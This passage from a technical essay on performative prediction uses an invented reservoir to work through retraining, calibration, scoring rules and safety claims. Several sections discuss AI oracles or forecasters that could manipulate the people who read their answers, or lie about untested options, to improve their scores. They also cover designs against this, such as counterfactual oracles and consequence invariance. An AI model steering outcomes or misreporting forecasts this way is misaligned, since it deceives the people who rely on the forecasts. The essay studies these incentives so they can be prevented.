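- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters change by one unit, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε. They measure this with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to shift the data to turn one distribution into the other.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.
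- γ is the least curvature of the loss as the parameters vary. A loss with a large γ has a sharply defined minimum, so a small change in the data can't move the best model far.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two candidate models by at most εβ/γ, so the models get closer if this factor is below 1. In the demand example, the only parameter is the forecast F, and the loss is the squared error, (demand − F)². The slope of the loss changes by 2 for each unit of F or of demand, so β is 2, and its curvature γ is also 2. A change of one unit in the forecast moves demand by b, so ε is b. The condition is therefore b < 1, which is why updating worked with b = 0.5 and failed with b = 1.2.

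The condition guarantees convergence, but some systems converge without it. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions doesn't hold. When the loss has no curvature, even a very weak reaction can make the model alternate between two extremes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) covers later proofs of convergence in more general settings, including several forecasters retraining at the same time. For strong reactions, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a single stable model may not exist or may be very hard to compute, but shows that a random mixture of models can still be stable.

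The basic framework also assumes that people have no memory. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that in this framework the environment responds to each model as if it were the first. But residents who saved water last week because of a forecast that turned out far too high may ignore this week's, so b may fall from 0.5 to 0.2. The engineers would then have to measure the reaction again, just as they must re-measure the horizon after a policy change.

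### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

Perdomo returned to the 1954 question and proved that a forecaster can always be calibrated after people react to the forecast, even if a small change in the forecast can cause a sudden jump in the reaction, by choosing among forecasts at random. An algorithm makes forecasts for n rounds, adjusting to its errors and saving the forecasting rule from each round. For every later forecast, it picks one of the saved rules at random. With suitable algorithms, the calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that outcomes stay within a fixed range and that a forecast affects the outcome but not the information the forecaster starts from.

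The watering ban shows that forecasts can be calibrated in this way and still miss badly every day. Suppose the engineers toss a coin each morning to decide whether to publish 6.99 or 7.00 ML. Demand is 10 ML after the lower figure and 4 ML after the higher one. If they round the forecasts to one decimal place, every forecast becomes 7.0 ML, and demand averages 7 ML. Yet each forecast misses by about 3 ML. The average squared error is about 9, which matches the variance of demand, so the forecasts explain none of the variation from day to day.

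Perdomo's own example involves only a tiny reaction to the forecast. The event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is correct, but choosing randomly between 50% and a figure just above it is almost perfectly calibrated. The theorem tests calibration only with functions that vary smoothly with the forecast, which can't distinguish two figures so close together. The average squared error of this random choice is about 0.25, the same as for forecasting a 50% chance of heads on a fair coin, and about the worst of any forecast. A forecaster who always published 0% would have an error of only 0.01, because the event would then happen 1% of the time.

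Perdomo concludes that good forecasts have to steer outcomes as well as match them. Whether that is desirable depends on the event, since a forecaster can lower the error just as much by publishing 100% and making the event almost certain. For the reservoir, the example shows only that calibration after publication isn't enough to support a horizon. The engineers also have to check that the forecasts distinguish one day from another.

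### Measuring a reaction

The engineers can't find b by comparing published forecasts with demand on ordinary days. Suppose that demand without a forecast would be 8 ML on cool days and 12 ML on hot ones, and that the engineers happen to publish the fixed-point forecasts, 5.33 and 8 ML. Demand then matches the forecast every day, so in the record it rises by 1 ML for each extra megalitre forecast, even though each extra megalitre forecast actually lowers demand by 0.5 ML. The weather confounds the comparison because it affects both the forecast and demand.

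The simplest remedy is to withhold the forecast on randomly chosen mornings. Suppose demand averages 10 ML on the mornings without a forecast and 6.67 ML on the mornings when the engineers publish a forecast of 6.67 ML. If demand varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 2 ML, comparing 50 mornings of each kind gives the difference of 3.33 ML with a standard error of 0.4 ML. Dividing the difference by the forecast gives b = 0.5, with a standard error of 0.06.

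This calculation assumes that the reaction is proportional to the forecast. To check this, the engineers have to vary the published number. They could randomly round 6.5 down to 6 on some mornings and up to 7 on others, which would mislead residents only slightly. But a difference of 1 ML in the forecast changes demand by only 0.5 ML, so measuring b with a standard error of 0.1 would take 800 mornings of each kind, or more than four years. With a difference of 4 ML, 50 of each would be enough, but the engineers would be publishing figures they know to be wrong, and residents who noticed would stop believing the forecasts.

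Two other problems can spoil such a trial:

- Residents may react to a missing forecast. If they remember yesterday's figure or take silence as good news, the mornings without a forecast don't show what demand would be if nobody had ever published one.
- People pass forecasts on. If the engineers send the forecast to half the farms, the other farmers may hear it from their neighbours, and the measured difference will be too small. It is better to randomise by day or by valley than by farm.

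The random choice also has to be independent of the weather. If the engineers withhold forecasts they feel unsure of, the mornings without a forecast will differ from the rest in other ways too.

When nobody can randomise, a natural experiment may help. At the reservoir, for example, the website might fail for a week for reasons unrelated to water. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* uses a period when British constituencies voted on different days, so people who voted late could know how others had voted. If late constituencies moved further towards the party that was ahead, their voters may have been reacting to the early results, or the places that voted late may have differed from those that voted early. Researchers therefore have to compare each constituency with its own results in previous elections or with similar places.

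### Evidence from elections

Voters may move towards the leading candidate, which researchers call a bandwagon effect, or towards the trailing one, an underdog effect. *Asymmetric Information and the Electoral Momentum of Public Opinion Polls* (Cukierman, 1986) uses a mathematical model to show how a bandwagon can arise among rational voters. Some voters know how able the candidates are, and the others try to infer it from the polls. If the electorate shifts to the right, support for the right-wing candidate rises in the poll. Less informed voters attribute part of the increase to the candidate's ability, and some of them switch. The candidate then wins by more than they would have without the poll, so the poll can mispredict the result even if it has no sampling error.

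The evidence on real voters is less clear. In a survey experiment with American citizens, Besco (2016) found that partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was far behind in the polls, and that those who often talked about their vote with others were especially sensitive to the polls. But people may vote differently from what they tell a researcher. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues report in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published studies differ on the strength of both effects. The two effects can also cancel out. If a forecast moves three voters in a hundred towards the leader and three towards the trailing candidate, the result stays the same even though six people changed their vote.

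Betting markets provide more detailed data, because traders update their forecasts every few minutes. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) examines the 2024 US presidential election on Polymarket, a betting website whose prices serve as public probabilities. After the June debate between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, the price of a bet on Trump rose by 11.1 percentage points, but only 2.0 points remained four hours later. After the attempt to assassinate Trump in July, the price rose by 10.9 points and stayed there.

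Nechepurenko argues that lasting moves like the one in July have more influence on donors, journalists and politicians, and combines three features of the trading into an index of this influence. The July move scores about 0.68 and the debate move about 0.15. The trading data didn't include one of the features, how far a few large traders dominate the market, so Nechepurenko assumed a moderate value for all the events. The scores describe only how the price behaved. Nechepurenko acknowledges that showing that people reacted to the price requires an estimate of its effect on the outcome, and cites earlier research by Rothschild and Malhotra that found the effects of public forecasts to be mixed and often overstated.

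Biden's withdrawal from the race shows why that effect is hard to estimate. The market's probability that he would withdraw reportedly rose from about 19% before the debate to 33% during it and about 50% the next day. Donors who then lost confidence in him had seen both the debate and the odds. A researcher would need to find price moves unrelated to the news, such as a jump after one large purchase in a market with few traders, and then check whether donations changed in the following hours. The reservoir engineers can avoid this difficulty by tossing a coin to decide whether to publish tomorrow's forecast.

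## Making and scoring forecasts that people will act on

Engineers who know that people react to their forecasts have to decide what to publish and how to judge it. They could look for the fixed-point forecast, which is correct after people have reacted to it, but it may not exist, and finding it requires knowing how people would react to each possible forecast. They could instead publish a separate forecast for each action people might take, forecast only over periods too short for anyone to react, or test the model on days when nobody reads its forecasts.

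### One forecast for each action

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses an example in which no single forecast can be correct. Policy makers read a forecast of the probability of many Covid-19 cases. If it is above one half, they impose social distancing and few cases follow. Otherwise they do nothing and many cases follow. The same problem arises in the town that bans garden watering when the demand forecast reaches 7 ML.

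A conditional forecast avoids the problem by giving one forecast for each action, here "many cases without distancing, few cases with it". Policy makers' reaction determines which half of the forecast applies, but it can't make either half false. Those who want few cases choose distancing, and few cases follow, as forecast. The forecast would still be correct if they ignored it and did nothing.

The same method works for the town. The engineers can publish "10 ML without a ban, 4 ML with one", and they will be right whatever the council decides, as long as residents react only to the ban.

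Boeken and colleagues call this condition forecast invariance. It means that once the action is known, the choice of forecast makes no further difference to the outcome:

P(outcome | action, do(forecast)) = P(outcome | action)

Boeken and colleagues' first theorem concerns a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The diagram guarantees a correct conditional forecast if and only if conditioning on the action blocks every path between the forecast and the outcome. If a path stays open, they can construct a system that fits the diagram and makes every forecast wrong. A particular system with an open path may still have a correct forecast, as the town did at 6.67 ML when residents reacted directly to the published figure.

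A forecast can still affect its own outcome if people react to it in a way that it doesn't condition on. If residents read "10 ML without a ban" and save water anyway, demand without a ban might be only 7 ML. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a similar problem for a bank that predicts defaults. The bank can account for defaults caused by high interest rates by making a separate prediction for each rate. But customers may also change their payment habits to get a better prediction, whatever rate they are charged. The engineers could add residents' saving to the conditions, but with three levels of saving they would need six forecasts instead of two.

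A hidden cause of both the action and the outcome also leaves a path open between the forecast and the outcome. Suppose the council bases the ban partly on the forecast and partly on its own knowledge of a coming hot spell. A ban after a low forecast suggests that the council expects heat, so demand will probably be higher than under a ban that follows a high forecast. Demand under a ban therefore varies with the forecast, even though residents never read it.

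Even when every path is blocked, nobody can directly check a forecast for an action that wasn't taken. In the epidemic example, policy makers always choose distancing, so a forecaster who was wrong about what would happen without it would have the same perfect record as one who was right. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021) say in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* that long-term scenarios usually have this weakness, because they describe policies that governments didn't follow.

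### Reaction time as a limit on the horizon

Bracher and colleagues studied short-term forecasts instead. From October to December 2020, thirteen teams forecast weekly Covid-19 cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead. The evaluation focused on forecasts one and two weeks ahead, because unforeseen changes in health policy would affect them less. For Germany, the table gives the average error of the teams' median forecast and of a simple forecast that next week's number will equal last week's.

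| | One week ahead | Two weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cases, median forecast | 11,534 | 37,620 |
| Cases, no change | 18,475 | 32,690 |
| Deaths, median forecast | 200 | 334 |
| Deaths, no change | 479 | 835 |

By the second week, the median forecast of cases had a larger error than a no-change forecast. For deaths, the median forecast still had the smaller error, and several models beat the no-change forecast even three or four weeks ahead. Bracher and colleagues point out that deaths respond later than cases. Many people who will die in three weeks are already infected, and a new policy can't change that.

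This is evidence that a horizon depends partly on how quickly people can change the outcome. It doesn't show how much of the error came from policy, because Germany also changed its testing rules during the period. Case numbers also levelled off for about half of that time, which favoured the simple forecast. The study also didn't measure whether the forecasts themselves led governments to act.

A hypothetical example at the reservoir shows how this limit differs from the model's own error. Suppose farmers who read a forecast that the level will fall need two days to set up their pumps. From the third day, their pumping lowers the level by an extra 0.08 m a day, which the model doesn't predict. If the error this pumping causes is unrelated to the model's own error, the typical total error is the square root of the sum of their squares.

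| Lead time (days) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own error (m) | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Error from pumping (m) | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Total error (m) | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.42 |

At the 0.30 m tolerance, the horizon falls from six days to four after the forecast is published. Halving the model's first-day error would raise the passive horizon to eight days, but would raise the horizon after publication only to five. A perfect model of the water would also reach only five days, because the pumping alone causes an error of 0.32 m on day six. To forecast further ahead, the engineers would have to predict what the farmers do.

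For the first two days, the engineers need to know about pumping that earlier forecasts have already set off, but not how farmers will react to today's forecast. They also have to check that the reaction time stays the same. If farmers install pumps that start automatically when a new forecast appears, the two days shrink to minutes.

Short-term forecasts also give people less chance to change the outcome, but they can still help people prepare for it. For example, a hospital can open more beds for patients who are already infected.

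### Forecasts that nobody reads

The engineers can also remove the reaction from the test. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose this for oracles, which are AI systems that can only answer questions. An oracle that earns a reward for what happens after people read its answer could gain by manipulating them. In their design, the counterfactual oracle, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. On all other occasions people read the answer, but the oracle earns nothing:

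reward = I × score, where I is 1 if nobody sees the answer and 0 otherwise

The oracle therefore scores highest by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. That outcome doesn't depend on the answer, so the oracle doesn't need to find a fixed point and can't raise its score by influencing readers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies with profits between 0 and 25. If people read the forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after people read a forecast of 6. As a small neural network learned from the unread forecasts, its error on them fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not. By this formula, a forecast that would be exactly right if unread is too low by 30% of the original profit once people read it, which gives a typical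 error of about 4.4 across the companies. For the company that would have earned 6, the fixed-point forecast, which is still correct after people read it, is 10.5.

Testing forecasts that nobody has read therefore leaves out how people react to them. The town's forecast of 10 ML would pass such a test, although it was 5 ML too high once the engineers published it. But people want a warning to tell them what will happen if nobody acts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask an oracle about future risks, we want its predictions to become self-negating prophecies.

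Armstrong and O'Rourke set two conditions that make the test harder to run. First, someone must still be able to observe the outcome when the oracle's answer is hidden. For example, the oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if someone tries the treatment without seeing the answer. Second, nobody may put the same question to another oracle, because people would react to that oracle's answer.

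The second condition matters at the reservoir because the engineers publish a new forecast every morning. Monday's six-day forecast gets a fair test only if nobody reads the forecasts of the next five mornings either. If the engineers withhold each morning's forecast with a probability of 10%, all six forecasts will go unread in only about one in a million runs of six mornings. They would have to withhold forecasts in six-day blocks, and withholding one block in ten would give them only about six tests a year. They also can't withhold a flood warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an oracle whose forecasts are hidden only inside its planning model. Nobody has to withhold a real forecast, but the answer depends on how well the model represents a world without one.

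### How an accuracy score can reward steering

The engineers need a way to compare forecasters, who may be people or models. A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. It is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

The squared error is strictly proper when forecasts can't affect outcomes. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance, a report of 70% has an expected error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A report of 60% or 80% has an expected error of 0.22. In general, for a forecast f and a true probability p,

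expected squared error = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term measures how wrong the forecast is. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and it falls from 0.25 when the event's probability is 50% to 0.09 when it is 10% or 90%. A forecaster who can influence the event can improve the score by making the event more predictable.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts the probability of a bank run. Readers' reactions would make a published forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% correct. The expected squared error is 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at both 10% and 90%. The score therefore favours 10% and 90% over 60%, but it doesn't favour 10% over 90%, even though a bank run is much less likely at 10%.

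Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule can favour an incorrect forecast, as the squared error did for the performatively optimal model, even when a single correct forecast exists. They also simulated 948 random reactions with five possible outcomes. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it led to was 0.10, about equal to moving seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another.

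For events with two outcomes, they show that a suitable scoring rule can make this error as small as desired if the strength of the reaction has a known limit. Such a rule has to penalize errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained with it may predict badly where the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also constructs rules that discourage manipulation, for a particular model of two-outcome forecasts with audits.

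Conditional forecasts create another opportunity for steering. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm, which we can apply to two release plans. Plan A has a 50% chance of supplying both the town and the farms, and plan B has a 25% chance. The engineers carry out whichever plan has the higher forecast.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Plan chosen | Chance of success | Expected squared error |
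|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | A | 50% | 0.25 |
| 20% | 25% | B | 25% | 0.19 |

Lying about plan A improves the forecaster's score and halves the chance of success. The engineers can't detect the lie from the results, because they never carry out plan A, and the forecast for plan B is correct.

Engineers may reward steering without meaning to. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways this can happen. A model may search possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Competition may favour forecasters whose predictions influence events. A model trained on historical outcomes it couldn't change may still optimise its score when its forecasts can change the outcome. If engineers publish forecasts from ten models in turn and keep the model with the lowest error, they may be selecting for steering even though they trained every model on old records.

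### Scores that don't reward steering

Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't solve this problem in general, even if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. No such rule makes correct forecasts the best choice for every way people might choose actions, except rules that give every forecast the same score.

The proof uses a decision-maker who reacts badly to correct forecasts. Suppose plan C has a 5% chance of success, and the engineers choose it only when its forecast is exactly 10% and otherwise choose plan A. An honest forecast leads them to plan A, where the forecaster's expected error is 0.25. A forecaster who reports 10% for plan C has an expected error of 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.05. The false forecast scores better even though the engineers check it against the outcome.

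Boeken and colleagues offer two remedies. The first applies when people always choose the action with the highest predicted benefit. It scores the forecaster by the benefit that follows, plus a small bonus for accuracy. For the release plans, the benefit could be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the bonus could be 0.2 × (1 − squared error). The honest forecaster then expects a score of 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65, and the one who steers towards plan B expects 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.41. The bonus has to be smaller than the difference in expected benefit between any two actions, which is 0.25 here, or steering could again raise the forecaster's expected score.

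This remedy requires a measure of benefit that includes everything people care about. If the engineers count only the water supply, the forecaster gains nothing by steering them away from a plan that harms fish. Hudson makes a similar objection and adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes what people want or their ability to report it honestly.

The second remedy scores only how wrong the forecast is, leaving out how unpredictable the event was. The engineers don't know the true probability, so they estimate it from n occasions with the same action and the same forecast. If p̂ is the share of successes, the score for that action is

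(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

The subtraction corrects for chance variation in p̂. For example, if a plan succeeds on 8 of 20 occasions, a forecast of 50% scores 0.010 − 0.013 = −0.003, and a forecast of 80% scores 0.147. Lower scores are better. A correct forecast scores zero on average whether the event is easy or hard to predict, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the engineers towards plan B. But the score still doesn't penalize lying about a plan that the engineers never choose. The method also needs repeated cases, which are easier to find at a bank with thousands of similar customers than at a reservoir where every week is different.

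People can check the forecast for every action if they sometimes choose at random among all the actions. An older method by Chen and colleagues does this and gives more weight to the results of rarely chosen actions. Hudson objects that people often can't commit themselves to taking a sufficiently bad action at random. For example, the reservoir engineers couldn't agree to flood a village once in a thousand days so that a forecaster would report honestly.

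Hudson's remedy is to have two forecasters compete. Each one's score is their own accuracy minus the other's, so the two scores always add up to zero. The engineers use the more favourable of the two forecasts for each plan. Suppose the true probability for plan A is 50%, but both forecasters report 20%. The engineers choose plan B and both forecasters score zero. Either forecaster could instead report 50%, and the engineers would choose plan A. The honest forecaster's expected error would be 0.25 and the other's 0.34, so the honest one would gain 0.09. Making the outcome more predictable helps both forecasters equally, so it gives neither an advantage.

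Hudson proves that under this rule the engineers choose the best plan in every equilibrium, meaning whenever no forecaster can gain by changing their report alone. The main proof assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities, but two models trained on the same confounded log might both wrongly estimate that plan A has a 20% chance, and competition wouldn't give either an incentive to correct the other. Hudson also reports that competitive training improved accuracy and decision quality, but only in a toy environment.

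### Accurate forecasts that do harm

Even an honest and accurate forecast can lead to a bad outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) discusses this problem for prediction models in medicine. A hypothetical hospital illustrates how a model can even become more accurate because its use harms patients.

The hospital has 100 patients with tumour type A and 100 with type B. When everyone is treated, 60 type A patients and 40 type B patients survive, so a model predicts a higher risk of death for type B. The hospital could then reserve treatment for patients with better prospects or give extra care to those at higher risk. The table shows how each choice affects the model's AUC, counting tied pairs as half.

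| Use of the model | Survivors, type A | Survivors, type B | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, everyone receives the usual treatment | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| The hospital withholds treatment from type B | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |
| The hospital gives type B extra care | 60 | 60 | 0.50 |

Withholding treatment leads to 20 more deaths but raises the AUC, while extra care saves 20 lives but lowers the AUC to chance. A hospital that keeps a model only if its AUC holds up after deployment would therefore keep one used to withhold treatment and drop one used to direct extra care.

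Checking calibration would reveal the harm at first, because the model predicts 40% survival for type B and only 20% survive. But if the hospital retrains the model on the new patients, the model will predict 20% and be well calibrated again. The new data will seem to confirm that patients with type B have poor prospects, although half of those who would have survived with treatment died only because the hospital withheld it.

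To measure the model's benefit, the hospital has to compare survival with and without it, for example by choosing at random which wards use it. The reservoir engineers likewise need to measure whether publishing forecasts leads to more or fewer shortages, separately from measuring the forecasts' accuracy.

### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that makes predictions but has no goals of its own, so that it would have no reason to steer events. Its answers can still affect the world because people act on them. They warn that a system that maximised its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable.

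*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a training rule to prevent this, called consequence invariance. Training uses a fixed dataset, and developers may not reward or select a model for what happens after people use its predictions, so they may not choose between saved copies of the model by comparing their errors after deployment. They may add later outcomes to the dataset for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations. The rule conflicts with the first remedy of Boeken and colleagues, which rewards the forecaster for good outcomes.

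The predictor can still forecast the effects of publishing its own answers, because it treats publication as an intervention. The town's engineers could ask what demand will be if they publish 8 ML, and a correct predictor would answer 6 ML. This answer doesn't need to match the published figure, so the predictor doesn't have to find a fixed point.

Separate software, called the scaffold, decides what to publish using rules that people can inspect. If several forecasts would be correct after publication, the scaffold chooses among them. In the bank example, it could choose 10% over 90% because a bank run is harmful. If no forecast would be correct, it can choose one with nearly the smallest error. With the watering ban, even the best choice misses by about 3 ML. The scaffold also withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would add too much risk of harm. *AI Safety*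 (2026) describes a similar check on actions, in which a system proposes a software patch and a deployment layer compares the patch's predicted consequences with safety thresholds before allowing it.

Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. They assume that dangerous predictors are rare among predictors with similar training scores and that training doesn't favour them much by accident. The proof doesn't cover errors caused by too little data, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents built on the predictor. They specify what the system has to do but don't give a complete algorithm.

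A predictor with no incentive to steer outcomes can still be wrong about how people will react to its forecasts. If its dataset ends before the engineers first published a forecast, the data contain no examples of residents reading one. The engineers would still need to withhold some forecasts at random and include the results in the next dataset.

Forecasters who use an ordinary model can also follow part of the training rule. They need to measure the model's error after its forecasts are published to find the horizon that applies in use. But when they choose between models, they can compare errors on the blocks of days when nobody read the forecasts, since a model can't lower its error on those days by influencing readers.

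## Writing the horizon into a safety claim

Other people, such as the regulator who licenses the controller and the people who live below the dam, will rely on the horizon the engineers measure. If the engineers tell them only that "the horizon is six days", they can't know that the figure comes from the years when operators ran the dam, that it allows a typical error of 0.30 m, or that it may fail once farmers read the forecasts. The engineers have to include these conditions in the claim.

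### The decision contract

Yu and colleagues recommend that anyone who presents a world model for decision-making first declare a "decision contract". The contract names the family of tasks, the class of policies, the actions available, the horizon and the use, such as planning or comparing policies. A longer version adds entries such as the variables that matter for judging an outcome and how the model reports its uncertainty.

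Yu and colleagues propose the contract because researchers often support strong claims with weak evidence. In roughly forty works that used world models to control systems, evaluate policies or generate training data, they found essentially none that reported an exploitability gap. This gap is the return a model predicts for a policy optimised inside it, minus the policy's real return. They based the count on the measures in their survey tables, not on a full audit of every paper. A reader who sees "policy optimisation" as the declared use in a contract knows to ask for the size of this gap, though the contract doesn't close it.

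Their contract has no entry for the error allowance, for who sees the forecasts or for the events that end the claim's validity. A safety claim needs all three, as well as a precise list of the states it covers. For the invented reservoir, the engineers might write:

| Entry | Claim |
|---|---|
| Policies | The current version of the controller, comparing at most 500 release plans each morning |
| Actions | One small, medium or large release a day, which the controller sets directly |
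| Region | The combinations of level, release and rainfall on an attached list |
| Lead time | Three days from each morning's measured level |
| Error allowance | The real chance of a flood or of leaving the region is at most 0.01 |
| Audience | The controller and the operators on duty |
| End of validity | Any change to the controller, the model, the gates or the audience, and in any case after 12 months |

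The bare claim gives only the lead time, and for a different policy. The audience matters because farmers who read the forecasts can start pumping after two days. To publish the forecasts, the engineers have to shorten the claim to two days or include the pumping in it.

### Counting an exit as a failure

The region also helps with the step-by-step error bound, which requires the model's error in every state the controller visits. The engineers can't measure that error in states where the log has no examples, but they don't need it there if they count every departure from the region as a failure.

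Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the model's prediction and the real outcome distribution, for any state and action inside the region. The argument then has three steps:

- End a run as soon as a flood occurs or the state or release falls outside the region. The run counts as failed from then on, both in the real reservoir and in the model.
- After a failure, the real reservoir and the model no longer differ, because a failed run stays failed in both. Before a failure, they differ by at most ε a day.
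- Adding up these daily differences, as in the step-by-step bound, gives at most H × ε over H days.

This gives

P(harm or exit within H days) ≤ P̂(harm or exit within H days) + H × ε

where P is the real probability and P̂ the model's. Any flood within H days either happens inside the region or follows an exit, so the right-hand side also limits the real chance of a flood.

Because ε covers every state and action in the region, the bound doesn't depend on density ratios and holds even for a policy that searches for the model's mistakes. The modelled probability still depends on the policy, so the engineers have to name the controller in the claim.

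Suppose that ε is 0.0015 and the limit is 0.01:

| Days | Modelled chance of harm or exit | H × ε | Upper limit on the real chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.0045 | 0.0085 | Passes |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.0060 | 0.0120 | Fails |

The engineers can therefore claim three days. At four days they can't show that the chance of a flood is below 0.01, though this doesn't mean that a flood is likely. They could claim four days if they reduced ε to 0.001. With ε at 0.0015, they couldn't claim more than six days even for a controller with a modelled flood chance of zero, because seven days of model error add up to 0.0105.

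The choice of region affects both terms. In a narrower region, ε might fall to 0.0005, but the controller would leave it more often. If the modelled chance of failure within three days rose to 0.009, the total would be 0.0105. In a wider region, the modelled chance might fall to 0.001 while ε rose to 0.004, for a total of 0.013. Neither total would support the claim, so the engineers may have to try several regions.

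The engineers also have to say how often the three-day period repeats. A year has about 122 such periods, so a 0.01 chance of failure in each allows more than one failure a year on average. This may be acceptable if nearly all the failures are harmless exits, but not if they are floods. To keep the chance of failure below 1% a year, the engineers would need a limit of about 0.00008 for each period and an ε below 0.00003.

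### Establishing the largest error

The weak point of this bound is ε, because a held-out average doesn't establish the largest error. If an average of 0.0015 includes an error of 0.15 on one morning in a hundred, a controller that kept returning to that morning's conditions could accumulate an error of 0.45 in three days.

Ordinary testing finds such errors slowly. Suppose the model treats a certain jump in the water level as impossible. To show with 95% confidence that its real chance is below 0.0015 a day, the engineers would need about 2,000 days (five and a half years) in the same situation without a jump. For nine combinations of level and release, they would need 49 years.

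They have better chances with other kinds of evidence:

- Physical knowledge can reduce what they need to test. With a reliable water balance, they need a largest error for the inflow forecast alone.
- Structural limits can keep the controller away from the worst errors. A mechanical stop on the gates or software that rejects any release not on the list doesn't improve the model, but makes some of its mistakes impossible to reach.
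- Dense tests can cover a small region. Suppose the engineers test the model every 0.10 m in a trusted simulator and never find an error above 0.0010. If they can also show that the error changes by at most 0.01 per metre, then it can't exceed 0.0015 anywhere, because no level is more than 0.05 m from a tested one.

The number of tests needed grows quickly. Covering a 2 m range of levels takes 20 test points for one release size. If the engineers also test 20 values each of rainfall and soil wetness, they need 8,000 test points to cover every combination. The assumption of gradual change fails at the top of the spillway, so they would have to test the levels above and below it separately. The result applies to the real dam only as far as the simulator matches it.

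### Certifying a model piece by piece

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, developed a way to find the parts of an environment that an agent models accurately. Their proof covers agents that choose without randomness and look only at the current state. If such an agent's policy isn't optimal, then for any failure rate below 100%, it fails more often than that on some sufficiently long goal. Nobody can therefore certify it for all goals at once. Instead, they certify single transitions, meaning the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

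Their test infers this probability from the agent's choices. Suppose a medium release has a 0.72 probability of bringing the invented reservoir from a high to a middle level by the next day. The tester offers the agent two goals for nine tries: to make this happen exactly r times, or exactly r + 1 times. The larger number is the better choice as long as (r + 1)/10 is below 0.72, so an agent that acts on the true probability will choose seven over both six and eight. The tester then infers a probability between 0.7 and 0.8 and takes the midpoint, 0.75.

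With n tries, the error of this estimate is at most

1/[2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δ × p(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ)

Here p is the true probability, and δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's success on these goals may fall short of the best possible. For nine tries and a δ of zero, the limit on the error is 0.05, and the estimate of 0.75 is off by 0.03. To get the reservoir's ε of 0.0015 with three possible levels for the next day, the engineers could show that each probability is correct to within 0.001. This would take goals with 499 tries even if δ were zero.

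Lu and colleagues found that in a random environment with 20 states, the error on certified transitions fell as the number of tries grew, while the error on the others stayed high. They then built a maze with 625 states. The agent consistently fetched a key and opened a door when they placed these at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification.

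The engineers could use a list of certified transitions as the region in their claim. But testing which transitions pass requires the true probability, or a confident estimate of it. Lu and colleagues prove that an agent's behaviour alone isn't enough, because one can construct a false model in which a failing agent appears to do well. They describe certification as a "scoped audit" in a trusted test environment. The engineers can use it to check whether an agent acts correctly on facts they already know, but not to learn what a large release does at a low level if nobody has tried one.

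### What a fallback controller has to prove

Counting every exit as a failure is strict, because most exits wouldn't lead to a flood. The engineers could add a fallback controller, such as a simple rule or a team of operators, that takes over when the reservoir leaves the region. Let q be the largest chance of a flood after an exit, over all the states in which an exit could happen. Each exit then counts as q of a failure instead of a whole one:

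P(harm within H days) ≤ P̂(harm before any exit) + q × P̂(exit) + H × ε

Suppose the modelled 0.006 at four days consists of 0.001 for a flood inside the region and 0.005 for an exit. If q is 0.1, the limit on the real chance of a flood is 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.005 + 0.006 = 0.0075, and the engineers can claim four days. The fallback doesn't reduce H × ε, because the learned model may also be wrong about how often floods and exits occur.

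Before the engineers use a value of q below 1, they have to prove several things about the fallback:

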